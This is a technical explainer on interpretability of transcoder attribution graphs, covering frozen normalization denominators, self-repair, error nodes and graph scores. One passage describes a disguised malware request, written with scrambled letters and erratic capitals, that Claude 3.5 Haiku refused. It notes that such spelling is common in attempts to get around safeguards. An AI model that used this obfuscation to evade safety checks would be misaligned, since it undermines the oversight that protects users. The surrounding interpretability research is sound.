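$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma\odot\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\varepsilon}}+\beta, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma\odot\frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^2+\varepsilon}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ are the mean and variance of the entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero.

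The division is the only nonlinear step, because the denominator depends on $x$. If we ignore $\varepsilon$, doubling $x$ doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the quotient doesn't change, whereas a linear function's output would double.

### Why the true derivative is a poor guide to contributions

Suppose a feature reads the residual stream after RMSNorm. Let $w$ be its encoder vector with $\gamma$ folded in, and let $d(x)$ be the denominator. Apart from constants, the feature's preactivation is

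$$u(x) = \frac{w\cdot x}{d(x)}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is zero, then $u(cx) = u(x)$ for every positive number $c$. Changing $c$ has no effect, so the derivative with respect to $c$ is zero. At $c=1$, the chain rule turns this into

$$x\cdot\nabla u(x) = 0$$

The stream is a sum of vectors $v_s$ written by different sources, and gradient-times-input gives each source a contribution of $v_s\cdot\nabla u(x)$. These contributions add up to $x\cdot\nabla u(x)$, which is zero whatever the preactivation is. With the denominator frozen at $\bar d$, the gradient is $w/\bar d$, and the contributions add up to $w\cdot x/\bar d$, which is the preactivation.

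Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved the corresponding result for LayerNorm with $\varepsilon$ included. In the notation used here, it is

$$\sum_s v_s\cdot\nabla u(x) = \left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\varepsilon+\mathrm{Var}(x)}\right)u(x)$$

If the variance is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.00001, the contributions add up to about 0.001% of the preactivation.

In the two-token example, feature $g$ has a preactivation of 2.2. The table compares its contributions with a frozen denominator and with a live one, which the model recomputes whenever the stream changes. The attention weights stay frozen in both cases.

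| Source | Frozen denominator | Live denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding A | 0.533 | −0.053 |
| Feature $f$ at A | 0.600 | −0.016 |
| Error A | 0.067 | 0.037 |
| Embedding B | 0.800 | 0.096 |
| Error B | 0.200 | −0.064 |
| Total | 2.200 | 0.000 |

A graph made from the last column couldn't explain why $g$ has a preactivation of 2.2 rather than 0. But the numbers are correct derivatives, so if $f$ became slightly more active, $g$ would fall slightly.

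### What happens when a feature is switched off

The frozen edge from $f$ to $g$ is 0.6, so the local replacement model predicts that switching $f$ off will lower $g$ from 2.2 to 1.6. If the denominator is recomputed, $g$ rises slightly instead.

Without $f$, the stream at A is (1.5, 1.5), and the stream at B before normalization is (3.6, 2.4) instead of (4.8, 3.6). Its length is 4.327 instead of 6, so the preactivation of $g$ is

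$$\frac{2\times 3.6 + 1\times 2.4}{4.327} = 2.219$$

Switching off $f$ cut the numerator by 27.3%, from 13.2 to 9.6, but it also shortened the stream by 27.9%, so the quotient rose slightly. The four remaining sources had contributed a total of 1.6. Dividing by 4.327 instead of 6 made each contribution 39% larger, which brought the total to 2.219. The local replacement model misses this effect because it keeps dividing by 6.

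Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a general formula for the change in a logit when a researcher replaces an attention head's output. For a source that is removed entirely, and whose frozen edge to the target is $A$, it becomes

$$\Delta u = \left(\frac{d}{d'}-1\right)u - \frac{d}{d'}\,A$$

where $d$ and $d'$ are the denominators before and after the removal. The first term is the boost to the existing preactivation, and the second is the loss of the source, rescaled by the new denominator. In the example, $d/d'$ is 1.387, so the terms are 0.851 and −0.832, and $g$ rises by 0.019.

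The frozen edge correctly shows that $f$ supplied 0.6 of the preactivation of 2.2, but it doesn't reliably predict what would happen without $f$. The example exaggerates this problem, because $f$ supplies more than a quarter of a stream with only two dimensions. In a real model, a single feature usually makes up much less of the stream, so removing it should change the denominator less. However, researchers often change several related features at once and by large factors, which can change the denominator more.

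### Longer streams and hidden suppression

Denominators also change a lot with depth, since the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer in many models. Ameisen and colleagues saw this in their 18-layer model and note that Heimersheim and Turner had observed it in the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families.

Heimersheim and Turner conjectured that the growth makes room for new information. A layer could erase an old vector by writing its negative, or it could write something much larger, which raises the denominator and makes the old vector small after normalization. Layers must then repeatedly amplify any information that later layers still need. This would help explain why the per-layer transcoders had seven Copenhagen features in a row where the cross-layer transcoder needed features at only one layer.

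The stored denominators correctly make an old feature's edges small when its contribution has become small relative to the stream, but no edge shows which component caused this. Suppose another component adds (−3, 6) to the stream at B before normalization. This vector is at right angles to $g$'s encoder, (2, 1), so its edge to $g$ is zero. But it lengthens the stream from 6 to 9.77, which lowers $g$ from 2.2 to 1.35. A graph for the new input would show smaller edges from all the other sources and none from the component responsible. If a researcher added the vector as a perturbation to the old local replacement model, $g$ wouldn't change.

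When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both models, the changes in the local replacement model often pointed in roughly the right direction but could be very wrong in size. They suspect that the missing denominators explain this error. In the underlying model, a perturbation that lengthens the residual stream also raises the denominators, which limits its effect on later layers. They had also frozen the underlying model's attention patterns for the comparison, so changes in attention can't be the cause. Imperfect transcoders could still account for some of the mismatch.

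### Normalization as a form of self-repair

In *self-repair*, the rest of a model compensates for a removed component, so the removal does less damage than the component's direct effect suggests. Rushing and Nanda found that normalization does some of this repair, although they had expected later attention heads and MLPs to be responsible.

One experiment replaced the output of one head at a time with that head's output on unrelated text, and examined the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the correct answer's logit. For a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, this lowered the final normalization denominator on 91% of those tokens. Setting the head's output to zero lowered it on all of them. This is probably because components that promote the same token write in similar directions, so removing one shortens the residual stream vector.

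Even a small change in the denominator can matter because it rescales the whole logit. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15, and removing it lowers the denominator by about 2%. The remaining logit of 14.5 grows by about 2%, or 0.29, so the logit drops by 0.21 instead of 0.5.

When the researchers zeroed another last-layer head, the correct token's logit sometimes rose even though the head had been promoting that token, as in the two-token example. In Pythia-160M, the last layer's attention and MLP run in parallel, so only the final normalization could have reacted to the change. Across many layers and several models, normalization made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because self-repair varies greatly between tokens.

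They suggest that this kind of repair may be a side effect of the experiment rather than something the model learned to do. Removing a component can put the stream in a state that no real text would produce, and the denominator then responds to that state. They propose freezing normalization during such experiments as one remedy. This helps measure what a component contributes, but a researcher who wants to know how the deployed model will behave without the component has to let the denominators change.

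### The case from attribution research

Freezing denominators predates local replacement models. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of attribution methods, passes a model's output score backward and divides it among the inputs. Each layer should pass on the same total it received. Ali and colleagues showed that gradient-times-input breaks this rule at attention and, more severely, at normalization. They solved this by using `.detach()` calls to treat the attention weights and the denominators as constants, as *circuit-tracer* later did.

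They tested the two changes separately on nine datasets, most of them for classifying short texts. In one test, they replaced every word with an "unknown" token, then restored the words in order of attributed importance and recorded the probability of the correct class. A higher average probability means the method ranked the important words first. For the two datasets of images and molecules, they instead added parts of the input to an empty graph.

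| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | Hate speech in tweets | Mean of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.640 | 0.535 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.847 | 0.772 | 0.728 |
| Attention weights frozen | 0.855 | 0.797 | 0.737 |
| Denominators frozen | 0.907 | 0.829 | 0.777 |
| Both frozen | 0.908 | 0.838 | 0.783 |

Freezing the denominators improved the score on all nine datasets and accounted for most of the total gain. The models in the test ran normally, with live denominators, so this is better evidence for freezing than the fact that the contributions add up, which freezing guarantees.

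This result is compatible with the two-token example, where the live derivative gave the better forecast, because that forecast concerned one source and the test restores many words. Suppose two sources write the same vector and the stream contains nothing else. Removing either one leaves the normalized vector unchanged, and the live derivative gives both a contribution of zero. The frozen version gives each half the preactivation, which is more useful if both might change.

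Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, make a similar argument using an analogy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If two soldiers in a firing squad both shoot a prisoner, stopping only one would not save him, so testing each soldier separately would suggest that neither caused the death. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), tries to estimate what would happen if interacting components changed together.

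GIM freezes the normalization denominators but not the attention patterns. Edin and colleagues object that freezing attention discards potentially crucial information, so they let gradients pass through a softened version of the softmax. Like Arora and colleagues, they also halve gradients at multiplications to avoid double counting.

To measure how much each change mattered, they removed one change at a time and tested the resulting attributions on six datasets and five language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. *Sufficiency* measures how well the model keeps its prediction when it sees only the words ranked as most important. Without frozen denominators, sufficiency got worse in 29 of the 30 pairs of dataset and model. *Comprehensiveness* measures how much the prediction suffers when those words are missing. It got worse in 22 pairs, stayed the same in two and improved in six. Five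 of the six improvements were for Qwen-2.5 3B, so the benefit of freezing depends on the model as well as the measure.

Freezing the denominators was also less reliable on its own. When Edin and colleagues added only this change to gradient-times-input on a set of yes-or-no questions, sufficiency improved a lot for Llama-3.2 1B but got worse for Qwen-2.5 3B. Combining it with the correction for double counting gave larger gains. A local replacement model doesn't need that correction, because its backward pass treats attention patterns and MLP outputs as constants.

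Other comparisons give less evidence about the denominators. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared attributions for BERT with the effect of removing each input. They found that freezing the attention weights improved the match, especially in the middle and later layers, but they didn't vary the treatment of normalization. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) divided by the stored RMSNorm denominator and reported better attributions than several other methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Their method differs from the others in many ways, so the comparison can't show how much the frozen denominator helped.

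All these tests score input words, so they are only indirect evidence for freezing the denominators when computing edges between transcoder features. A more direct test would be to retrain a model without normalization, so that it has no denominators to freeze, and compare its graphs with the original's. But as with the sparse-attention models of Draye and colleagues, the new graphs would explain only the retrained model.

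## What do error nodes contain, and how much passes through them?

An error node supplies the part of one MLP's output at one token position that the transcoder missed, without explaining that part. In a graph for the 18-layer model, each position has 17 error nodes and an average of 88 active features, so roughly one node in six is an error node.

An error node contains a dense vector. A researcher can measure exactly how much it adds to any later feature, but has no good way to tell what it represents. Researchers label a transcoder feature by reading many texts that activate it. They have no such set of examples for an error vector, because it is specific to one position in one prompt, and the same layer's error generally points in a different direction on another prompt. The vector may also mix several concepts missing from the transcoder's features, and their effects on a later feature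 can cancel.

### Why paths stop at an error node

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Ameisen and colleagues write that they "pop out of nowhere". In the underlying model, though, the error is the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction, so it depends on the residual stream, as they both do.

In the two-token example, the original MLP computed the error at B from the embedding there, but the local replacement model stores it as a constant. To draw an edge from the embedding to the error, a researcher would have to explain how the MLP's neurons turned one into the other, and researchers train transcoders to avoid that task.

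A researcher who traces the inputs of feature $g$ backward therefore has to stop at the error. The graph shows the layer and position where the missing computation happened, but not what caused it. It also understates the influence of earlier nodes. Some of the effect of the embedding at B on $g$ passed through the part of the MLP's computation that the transcoder missed, and the graph attributes this effect to the error. A feature that mattered mainly through such missing parts would appear to have little influence.

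### What the transcoder may have missed

Part of the error comes from concepts that the transcoder never learned. Ameisen and colleagues point out that their dictionaries (the sets of features a transcoder has learned) are too small to cover every concept the model might represent. If the model represents a rare chemical and the CLT has no feature for it, the part of the MLP output that encodes that chemical ends up in the error nodes.

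Other concepts have a feature, but its preactivation falls just below the threshold on this prompt, so it writes nothing even if the MLP wrote a faint version of the concept. In a transcoder that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features, the same happens to a feature that ranks just below them.

Both causes seem to matter. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs of several sizes for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. Doubling the number of features lowered the unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling the number allowed to be active lowered it by about 9%.

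The errors also varied widely across layers. With ten active features per token in every layer, the unexplained share of the MLP output's variance was about 5–12% in the first few layers, more than 40% in layers 15 to 19, and less than 4% in the last. It is unfortunate that the errors were largest in the middle layers, because Ameisen and colleagues also found many of the more abstract features there.

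A third possibility is that some of what an MLP does can't be written as a short list of features. If the MLP makes small adjustments along hundreds of directions on every token, no small set of active features can reproduce them, however large the dictionary is.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

The most detailed study of this question, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), predates local replacement models and examines SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Engels and colleagues call the variance that an SAE leaves unexplained "dark matter", and Ameisen and colleagues later used the term for the contents of error nodes.

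They split the error into two parts:

$$x - \mathrm{SAE}(x) = Wx + r(x)$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector and $W$ is the matrix that best predicts the error from $x$. They call $Wx$ the linear error and the remainder, $r(x)$, the nonlinear error. They fitted $W$ on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others.

About half of the error was linear in $x$, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction, and a linear function of $x$ usually explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. Larger SAEs also tended to have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones, so the errors are far from random.

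The linear error shrank as the dictionaries grew, with the number of active features held about constant. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly the same size across dictionaries whose widths differed by orders of magnitude. Engels and colleagues infer that concepts the SAE hasn't learned yet are mostly in the linear error, and that larger dictionaries alone may never remove the nonlinear error. In the other layers they examined, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as the dictionaries grew. It also fell when more features could be active at once, which suggests that the sparsity limit causes some of it.

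Further experiments supported splitting the error into linear and nonlinear parts. New SAEs trained on each part left 59% of the variance unexplained for the nonlinear part and 54% for the linear part, and the features from the nonlinear part were slightly harder to interpret. Another experiment kept the dictionary and the number of active features but replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of features. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so suboptimal feature selection by the encoder is probably not the main cause of the nonlinear error.

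The nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions. When the researchers added either part of the error back to the SAE's output inside Gemma 2 9B, the predictions recovered roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

They also tried to predict the error at one layer from SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into it. Each reconstruction explained at most about 10% of the error. So an error node's missing inputs might be partly recoverable from earlier features, but a simple linear map would leave most of the error unexplained.

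*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeated the split between linear and nonlinear error with SAEs trained only on clinical text. Their errors were smaller than those of general-purpose SAEs, but a larger share was nonlinear. This fits the idea that a dictionary with more capacity for its subject captures more of the linear structure, so what remains is mostly nonlinear.

No published study appears to have run the same test on transcoders, and there is reason to expect different results. An SAE is trained to reconstruct its input $x$, so if it output zero, its error would be $x$, which is linear in $x$. If a transcoder output zero, its error would be the whole MLP output, a nonlinear function of the input. The linear share of SAE error may therefore be partly a result of training SAEs to reconstruct their input.

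The nearest evidence comes from transcoders with a "skip connection", an extra linear map from the MLP's input to its output. Lindsey and colleagues found that adding one lowered the reconstruction error of PLTs at the same sparsity, so some of an ordinary transcoder's error is probably linear too. But on GPT-2 the connection generally didn't reduce the influence of error nodes in the graphs. They suspect that it passes on errors from previous layers, since its input is the whole residual stream, including what earlier transcoders failed to reconstruct.

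### Two ways to score a graph

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence involves error nodes. Both start by replacing every edge with its absolute value and dividing it by the total for all edges into the same target. Each node's inputs then sum to 1:

$$\hat A_{v,u} = \frac{|A_{u\to v}|}{\sum_{u'}|A_{u'\to v}|}, \qquad B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \cdots$$

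The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and $B_{v,u}$ is the sum of the strengths of all paths from node $u$ to node $v$. If a feature supplies 0.5 of a logit's input and an embedding supplies 0.8 of that feature's input, the path from the embedding through the feature to the logit has strength 0.4.

The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output logit that starts at the embeddings. Only embeddings and error nodes have no inputs, so every path traced backward from the logit ends at one or the other. For the same reason, a path that starts at an embedding can't pass through an error node. The score therefore measures how much of the influence can be traced all the way back to the prompt.

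The *completeness score* looks at one step at a time. For each feature and for the logit, it takes the share of incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes, then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the logit. In the notation of Zhuo and colleagues, for a single output logit $t$:

$$\mathrm{Replacement} = \sum_{e} B_{t,e}, \qquad \mathrm{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\,f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}$$

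The index $e$ runs over embeddings, $v$ runs over the features and the logit, and $f_v$ is the share of $v$'s input that comes from non-error nodes. The logit has weight 1.

The two-token example shows how the scores behave if $g$ replaces the logit. The table compares the original transcoder with the two bad ones from the discussion of guarantees, which also reproduced every activation perfectly.

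| Transcoder | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Feature $f$ with the decoder (−5, 7) | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| No active features | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Unlike the match in activations, the scores depend on the quality of the transcoder. But the transcoder with no active features still scores 0.61, because the embeddings reach $g$ directly through attention and the residual stream. So a replacement score of 0.6 doesn't mean the transcoder accounts for 60% of what the MLPs did.

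### Scores on real prompts

For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report these scores.

| Transcoders | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| PLTs | 0.37 | 0.78 |

The two graphs for the "telephone" prompt are almost equally complete at each step. The CLT's much higher replacement score probably comes mostly from its shorter paths, because each extra step can add more error. If every node received the same share of its input from errors, a completeness of 0.80 per step would bring the replacement score down to 0.61 after about 2.2 steps, and a completeness of 0.78 would bring it down to 0.37 after four. These lengths are close to the averages of 2.3 and 3.7 steps that the researchers measured on the capital-city prompt.

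These scores are for one prompt. Averaged over 260 passages from the Pile, scores improved more from switching from PLTs to a CLT than from any other change in method, while adding features gave large but diminishing gains. Zhuo and colleagues tested four kinds of CLT on Qwen3-8B and found average replacement scores of 0.58 to 0.62 and completeness scores of 0.89 to 0.90 across 100 prompts. For CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95.

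The scores depend partly on the choice of prompts, so they don't show that the last two models are better explained. Zhuo and colleagues kept only prompts where the next word was fairly rare, hadn't appeared earlier and wasn't too easy to predict. Length may matter too. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which used SAE features on 300 conversations, both scores rose as the conversations got longer. The researchers left the cause open.

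The number of active features also affects the scores. Of the four CLTs for Qwen3-8B, the one with JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction, with 32% of the variance unexplained, but the second-best replacement score. It had 452 active features per token, while the others had 289 to 360, so influence had more features to pass through. Shabalin and Piotrowski note the extreme case, a graph made from all of an MLP's neurons, which has a replacement score of 1. This graph has no errors because it doesn't simplify the MLP. The scores are most useful for comparing transcoders with similar numbers of active features, on the same model and prompts.

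Because the scores use absolute values, they can exaggerate the role of errors. Two error nodes that contribute 2 and −2 to a feature have no combined effect, but they count as 4 units of influence. The scores can also understate the role of a single error node, because opposing contributions within it cancel before they are measured. The scores also count every feature as explained, even if its label is vague or wrong.

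Researchers usually read a pruned graph, which usually has a lower completeness score than the full one because Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as errors. For another acronym prompt, their default pruning reduced the graph from 236 nodes to 55 and its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70.

### A refusal with no traceable cause

Average scores can hide prompts on which the method fails completely. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a disguised request for malware. The request, written with scrambled letters and erratic capitals, is for an office macro that searches for passwords and secretly sends them out.

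The graph contains features related to refusal, active on the first tokens of the model's reply. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so a researcher can't trace the refusal features back to anything in the request. Haiku may have unscrambled the words and recognised a request to steal passwords, or it may have reacted to the strange spelling, which is common in attempts to get around a model's safeguards. These explanations lead to different predictions about what else the model will refuse, and the graph doesn't show which is right.

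The researchers aren't surprised by the failure, because the prompt is so unlike typical text that the CLT probably predicts the MLP outputs badly. But error nodes also cause problems on less unusual prompts. After several groups had tried the method on open models, Lindsey and colleagues reported that in many cases error nodes were "simply too prevalent" for them to trace the important circuits.

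## Can error terms be made smaller or avoided?

Researchers can shrink the error terms by giving the transcoder more features, choosing the active features better, or adding a linear path beside the features, but some error always remains. Using the MLP's own neurons as the nodes of the graph removes the error completely, but researchers disagree about how readable neurons are, and there are far more of them.

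### More features

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million features for the 18-layer model and with up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Reconstruction improved with size, but the larger CLTs also trained for longer, and the ones for Haiku had a heavier sparsity penalty. Zhuo and colleagues separated these effects by fixing the amount of training text and the number of active features. In their CLTs for Qwen3-8B, the share of variance left unexplained (FVU) followed two power laws:

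$$\mathrm{FVU}\propto m^{-0.16}, \qquad \mathrm{FVU}\propto k^{-0.13}$$

Here $m$ is the number of features per layer, and $k$ is the average number active per layer. At these rates, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features or about 200 times as many active features per layer. These are rough extrapolations, because the researchers varied each number only fourfold, but they suggest that size alone won't remove the error.

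Memory is already a problem at the present size. The residual stream of Qwen3-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so a CLT with 32,768 features in each of 36 layers has about 89 billion decoder parameters, roughly eleven times the model's own parameter count.

Larger dictionaries tend to divide concepts more finely, which researchers call *feature splitting*. In the "during" example, where no feature was active on all twelve prompts, each feature may represent a different kind of context in which the word comes next. Feature splitting can make it hard to tell whether Haiku uses the same mechanism on two prompts, because the two graphs may contain different features even when it does.

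A related problem is *feature absorption*, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. Suppose a transcoder has a feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The "lion" feature can also produce the L feature's output. The L feature then stays off on "lion", and a label such as "starts with L" is wrong for that word. The sparsity penalty favors this arrangement because it uses one fewer active feature without increasing the error.

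Ameisen and colleagues work around feature splitting by grouping related features into "supernodes". In the "DAG" example, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but the acronym depends only on the word starting with D, so the researchers treat them as one node. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. Smaller CLTs would need less grouping but would leave larger errors. A dictionary with both general and specific features might avoid this trade-off, and several researchers have proposed SAEs of this kind.

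### A shared budget for active features

A CLT can also reduce the error without activating more features if it activates them where they help most. The simplest way to control the number of active features is TopK, which keeps the $k$ strongest features in each layer and sets the rest to zero. But some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others, so the same $k$ can be larger than necessary in one layer and too small in another.

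Cross-Layer TopK, which Zhuo and colleagues introduced in November 2026, gives each token one budget for the whole model. It ranks the features of all layers together by the score

$$s_i^\ell = \max(z_i^\ell, 0)\,\left\|W^\ell_{\mathrm{dec},i}\right\|$$

where $z_i^\ell$ is the feature's preactivation and $W^\ell_{\mathrm{dec},i}$ is the concatenation of its decoder vectors. The score is therefore the total length of what the feature would write. For Qwen3-8B, the CLT keeps the 360 features with the highest scores, an average of ten per layer.

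The researchers compared this design with three others with the same number of features. The first gave every layer ten active features, the second shared a budget of active features across all layers and all tokens in a training batch, and the third used JumpReLU with a penalty meant to bring the average down to 360 active features.

| How the CLT chooses active features | Active per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement score | Completeness score |
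|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Ten in every layer | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Budget shared across a batch | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

The graph scores are averages over the same 100 prompts. The batch budget did slightly better than Cross-Layer TopK during training, but it can't run on a single text without a fixed threshold for each feature. The thresholds that the researchers estimated from training batches were too high for rare features. JumpReLU never reached its target, and 41.2% of its features stayed inactive over about 8 million tokens, compared with 3.2% for Cross-Layer TopK. Its sparsity penalty differed from Ameisen and colleagues' penalty, so the table doesn't show how their recipe would have done.

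Compared with ten features in every layer, Cross-Layer TopK's shared budget lowered the unexplained variance by only 0.57 percentage points but raised the replacement score by 0.04. One reason is that the unexplained variance fell by 1.3 to 1.6 points in the hardest layers, 15 to 19, but rose in each of the last nine layers, by up to 2.2 points. Cross-Layer TopK gave 12 to 14 active features to most of layers 10 to 22 and fewer than one, on average, to the last layer.

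Shorter paths may also have raised the replacement score. If every node received the same share of its input from errors, the higher completeness score would raise the replacement score only from 0.577 to about 0.603. The rest of the gain could come from having fewer active features in late layers, which leaves fewer steps between the prompt and the output. In that case, part of the higher replacement score reflects shorter paths rather than a more accurate CLT.

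Fixing the number of active features also lets the training code skip the decoder vectors of inactive ones, which made each training step 2.9 times as fast. Some of the time saved could be used to train larger dictionaries.

### A linear path beside the features

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, write a transcoder with a skip connection, or *skip transcoder*, as

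$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1x+b_1) + W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

The first term is an ordinary transcoder with TopK features, and $W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,x$ is the added path.

The extra path helps because sparsity limits how an ordinary transcoder's output can vary. While the same 32 features stay active, the output can change in at most 32 directions, one for each decoder vector. A ReLU MLP is also linear while the same neurons stay active, but hundreds may be active at once, so its output can change in many more directions. The skip matrix can reproduce some of this variation without activating any features.

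Paulo and colleagues inserted both kinds of transcoder into Pythia-160M and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose. With 32 active features, it rose by 1.23% for the ordinary transcoders and 0.73% for the skip transcoders. With 64, it rose by 1.46% and 0.59%. The ordinary transcoders did worse with more active features, which is odd, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The skip transcoders' features were also slightly easier to interpret. When a language model used a feature's description to judge which texts activate it, its accuracy was 80.9% for skip transcoders and 78.7% for ordinary ones.

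In an attribution graph, the skip matrix $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$ adds a second linear route past every MLP. A vector can stay in the residual stream unchanged or be transformed by $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$. The backward pass must sum both routes, whereas with ordinary transcoders it treats the MLP outputs as constants. If the transcoder reads the normalized stream, the new route also includes division by the frozen normalization denominator.

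In the two-token example, the MLP at position B reads the embedding (2, 0) and writes (0, 1), and feature $f$ is off. A skip matrix that maps $(a, b)$ to $(0, a/2)$ would give exactly (0, 1), so the error at B would disappear. The 0.2 that the error contributed to feature $g$ would then come from the embedding at B, whose edge to $g$ would rise from 0.8 to 1.0.

The graph now traces this part of $g$'s input back to the prompt, which isn't possible with an error node. But it doesn't show what the MLP did, because the matrix is part of the edge and has no node of its own. Paulo and colleagues left the matrix uninterpreted. They expected skip transcoders to give better circuits but didn't test this, and the GPT-2 results from Lindsey and colleagues give the idea little support.

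### Neurons leave no remainder

An MLP's own neurons reproduce its output exactly because the output is, by definition, a sum of what they write:

$$y = b + \sum_i n_i\,w_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $w_i$ is the fixed vector it writes to the residual stream, and $b$ is a bias, which many recent models omit. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore describes a neuron as a steering vector whose strength depends on the context. If every neuron is a node in the graph, no error term is needed.

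The MLP in the two-token example could consist of two ReLU neurons. One reads the stream along (0, 1) and writes (1, 0), and the other reads along (0.5, 0.25) and writes (0, 1). At A, their activations are 2 and 1, which gives the true output (2, 1). At B, they are 0 and 1, which gives (0, 1). The neurons contribute 0.867 to $g$ and the embeddings contribute 1.333, for the usual total of 2.2.

The difficulty is the number of neurons. Qwen3-8B has 12,288 in each layer, or about 442,000 across its 36 layers for every token, and in principle all of them can contribute. The CLT of Zhuo and colleagues has 360 active features. To get a graph of a similar size, a researcher has to drop the weakest neurons, and whatever those neurons wrote becomes an error term:

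$$y = b + \sum_{i\in S} n_i\,w_i + e, \qquad e = \sum_{i\notin S} n_i\,w_i$$

The set $S$ contains the neurons that the researcher keeps. If the researcher kept only activations above 1.5, the toy graph would lose one neuron at each position. The error at both A and B would be the missing vector (0, 1), and the two errors together would contribute 0.333 to $g$'s input, or 15% of the total.

This kind of error is easier to investigate than a transcoder's. A researcher who finds that an error node matters can split it back into neurons and trace each neuron's inputs.

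Ameisen and colleagues used thresholded neurons as a baseline for the 18-layer model. They set every neuron activation below a threshold to zero and varied the threshold. Stronger activations were easier to interpret, so raising the threshold made the remaining neurons easier to interpret but left a larger error. For the graph comparison, they chose the threshold at which neurons were about as interpretable as the features of their smallest CLTs. CLTs and PLTs did substantially better than the neurons on every measure.

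The result depends partly on how researchers choose and use the neurons. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison, the strongest neurons, used with a trained linear map, did better than transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues themselves expected graphs made from raw neurons to be useful.

Neurons also lengthen the paths in a graph. Each one writes at a single layer, so a concept that the model repeatedly amplifies appears as a chain of neurons, as it does with per-layer transcoders.

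### The new case for neurons

Researchers turned to learned features largely because individual neurons seemed uninterpretable. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. OpenAI used language models to describe neurons and judged only about 1.7% of them interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued in October 2026 that researchers had misread much of the evidence. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, started the OpenAI project and helped find the best-known example of superposition, in which an image model seemed to store a car feature in a combination of dog neurons. The superposition account requires a later neuron to read the car feature back out of that combination, and he now thinks none does. He also reports that at least 99% of last-layer neurons are easy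 to interpret in a version of the same network with a better architecture but the same size and training data.

Cammarata audited neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things may have extended one job to related cases. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the audits preliminary, and the percentages depend on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

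*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gave more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that divides each MLP into many small ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the prediction loss by 2.9%. The researchers also traced which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the others.

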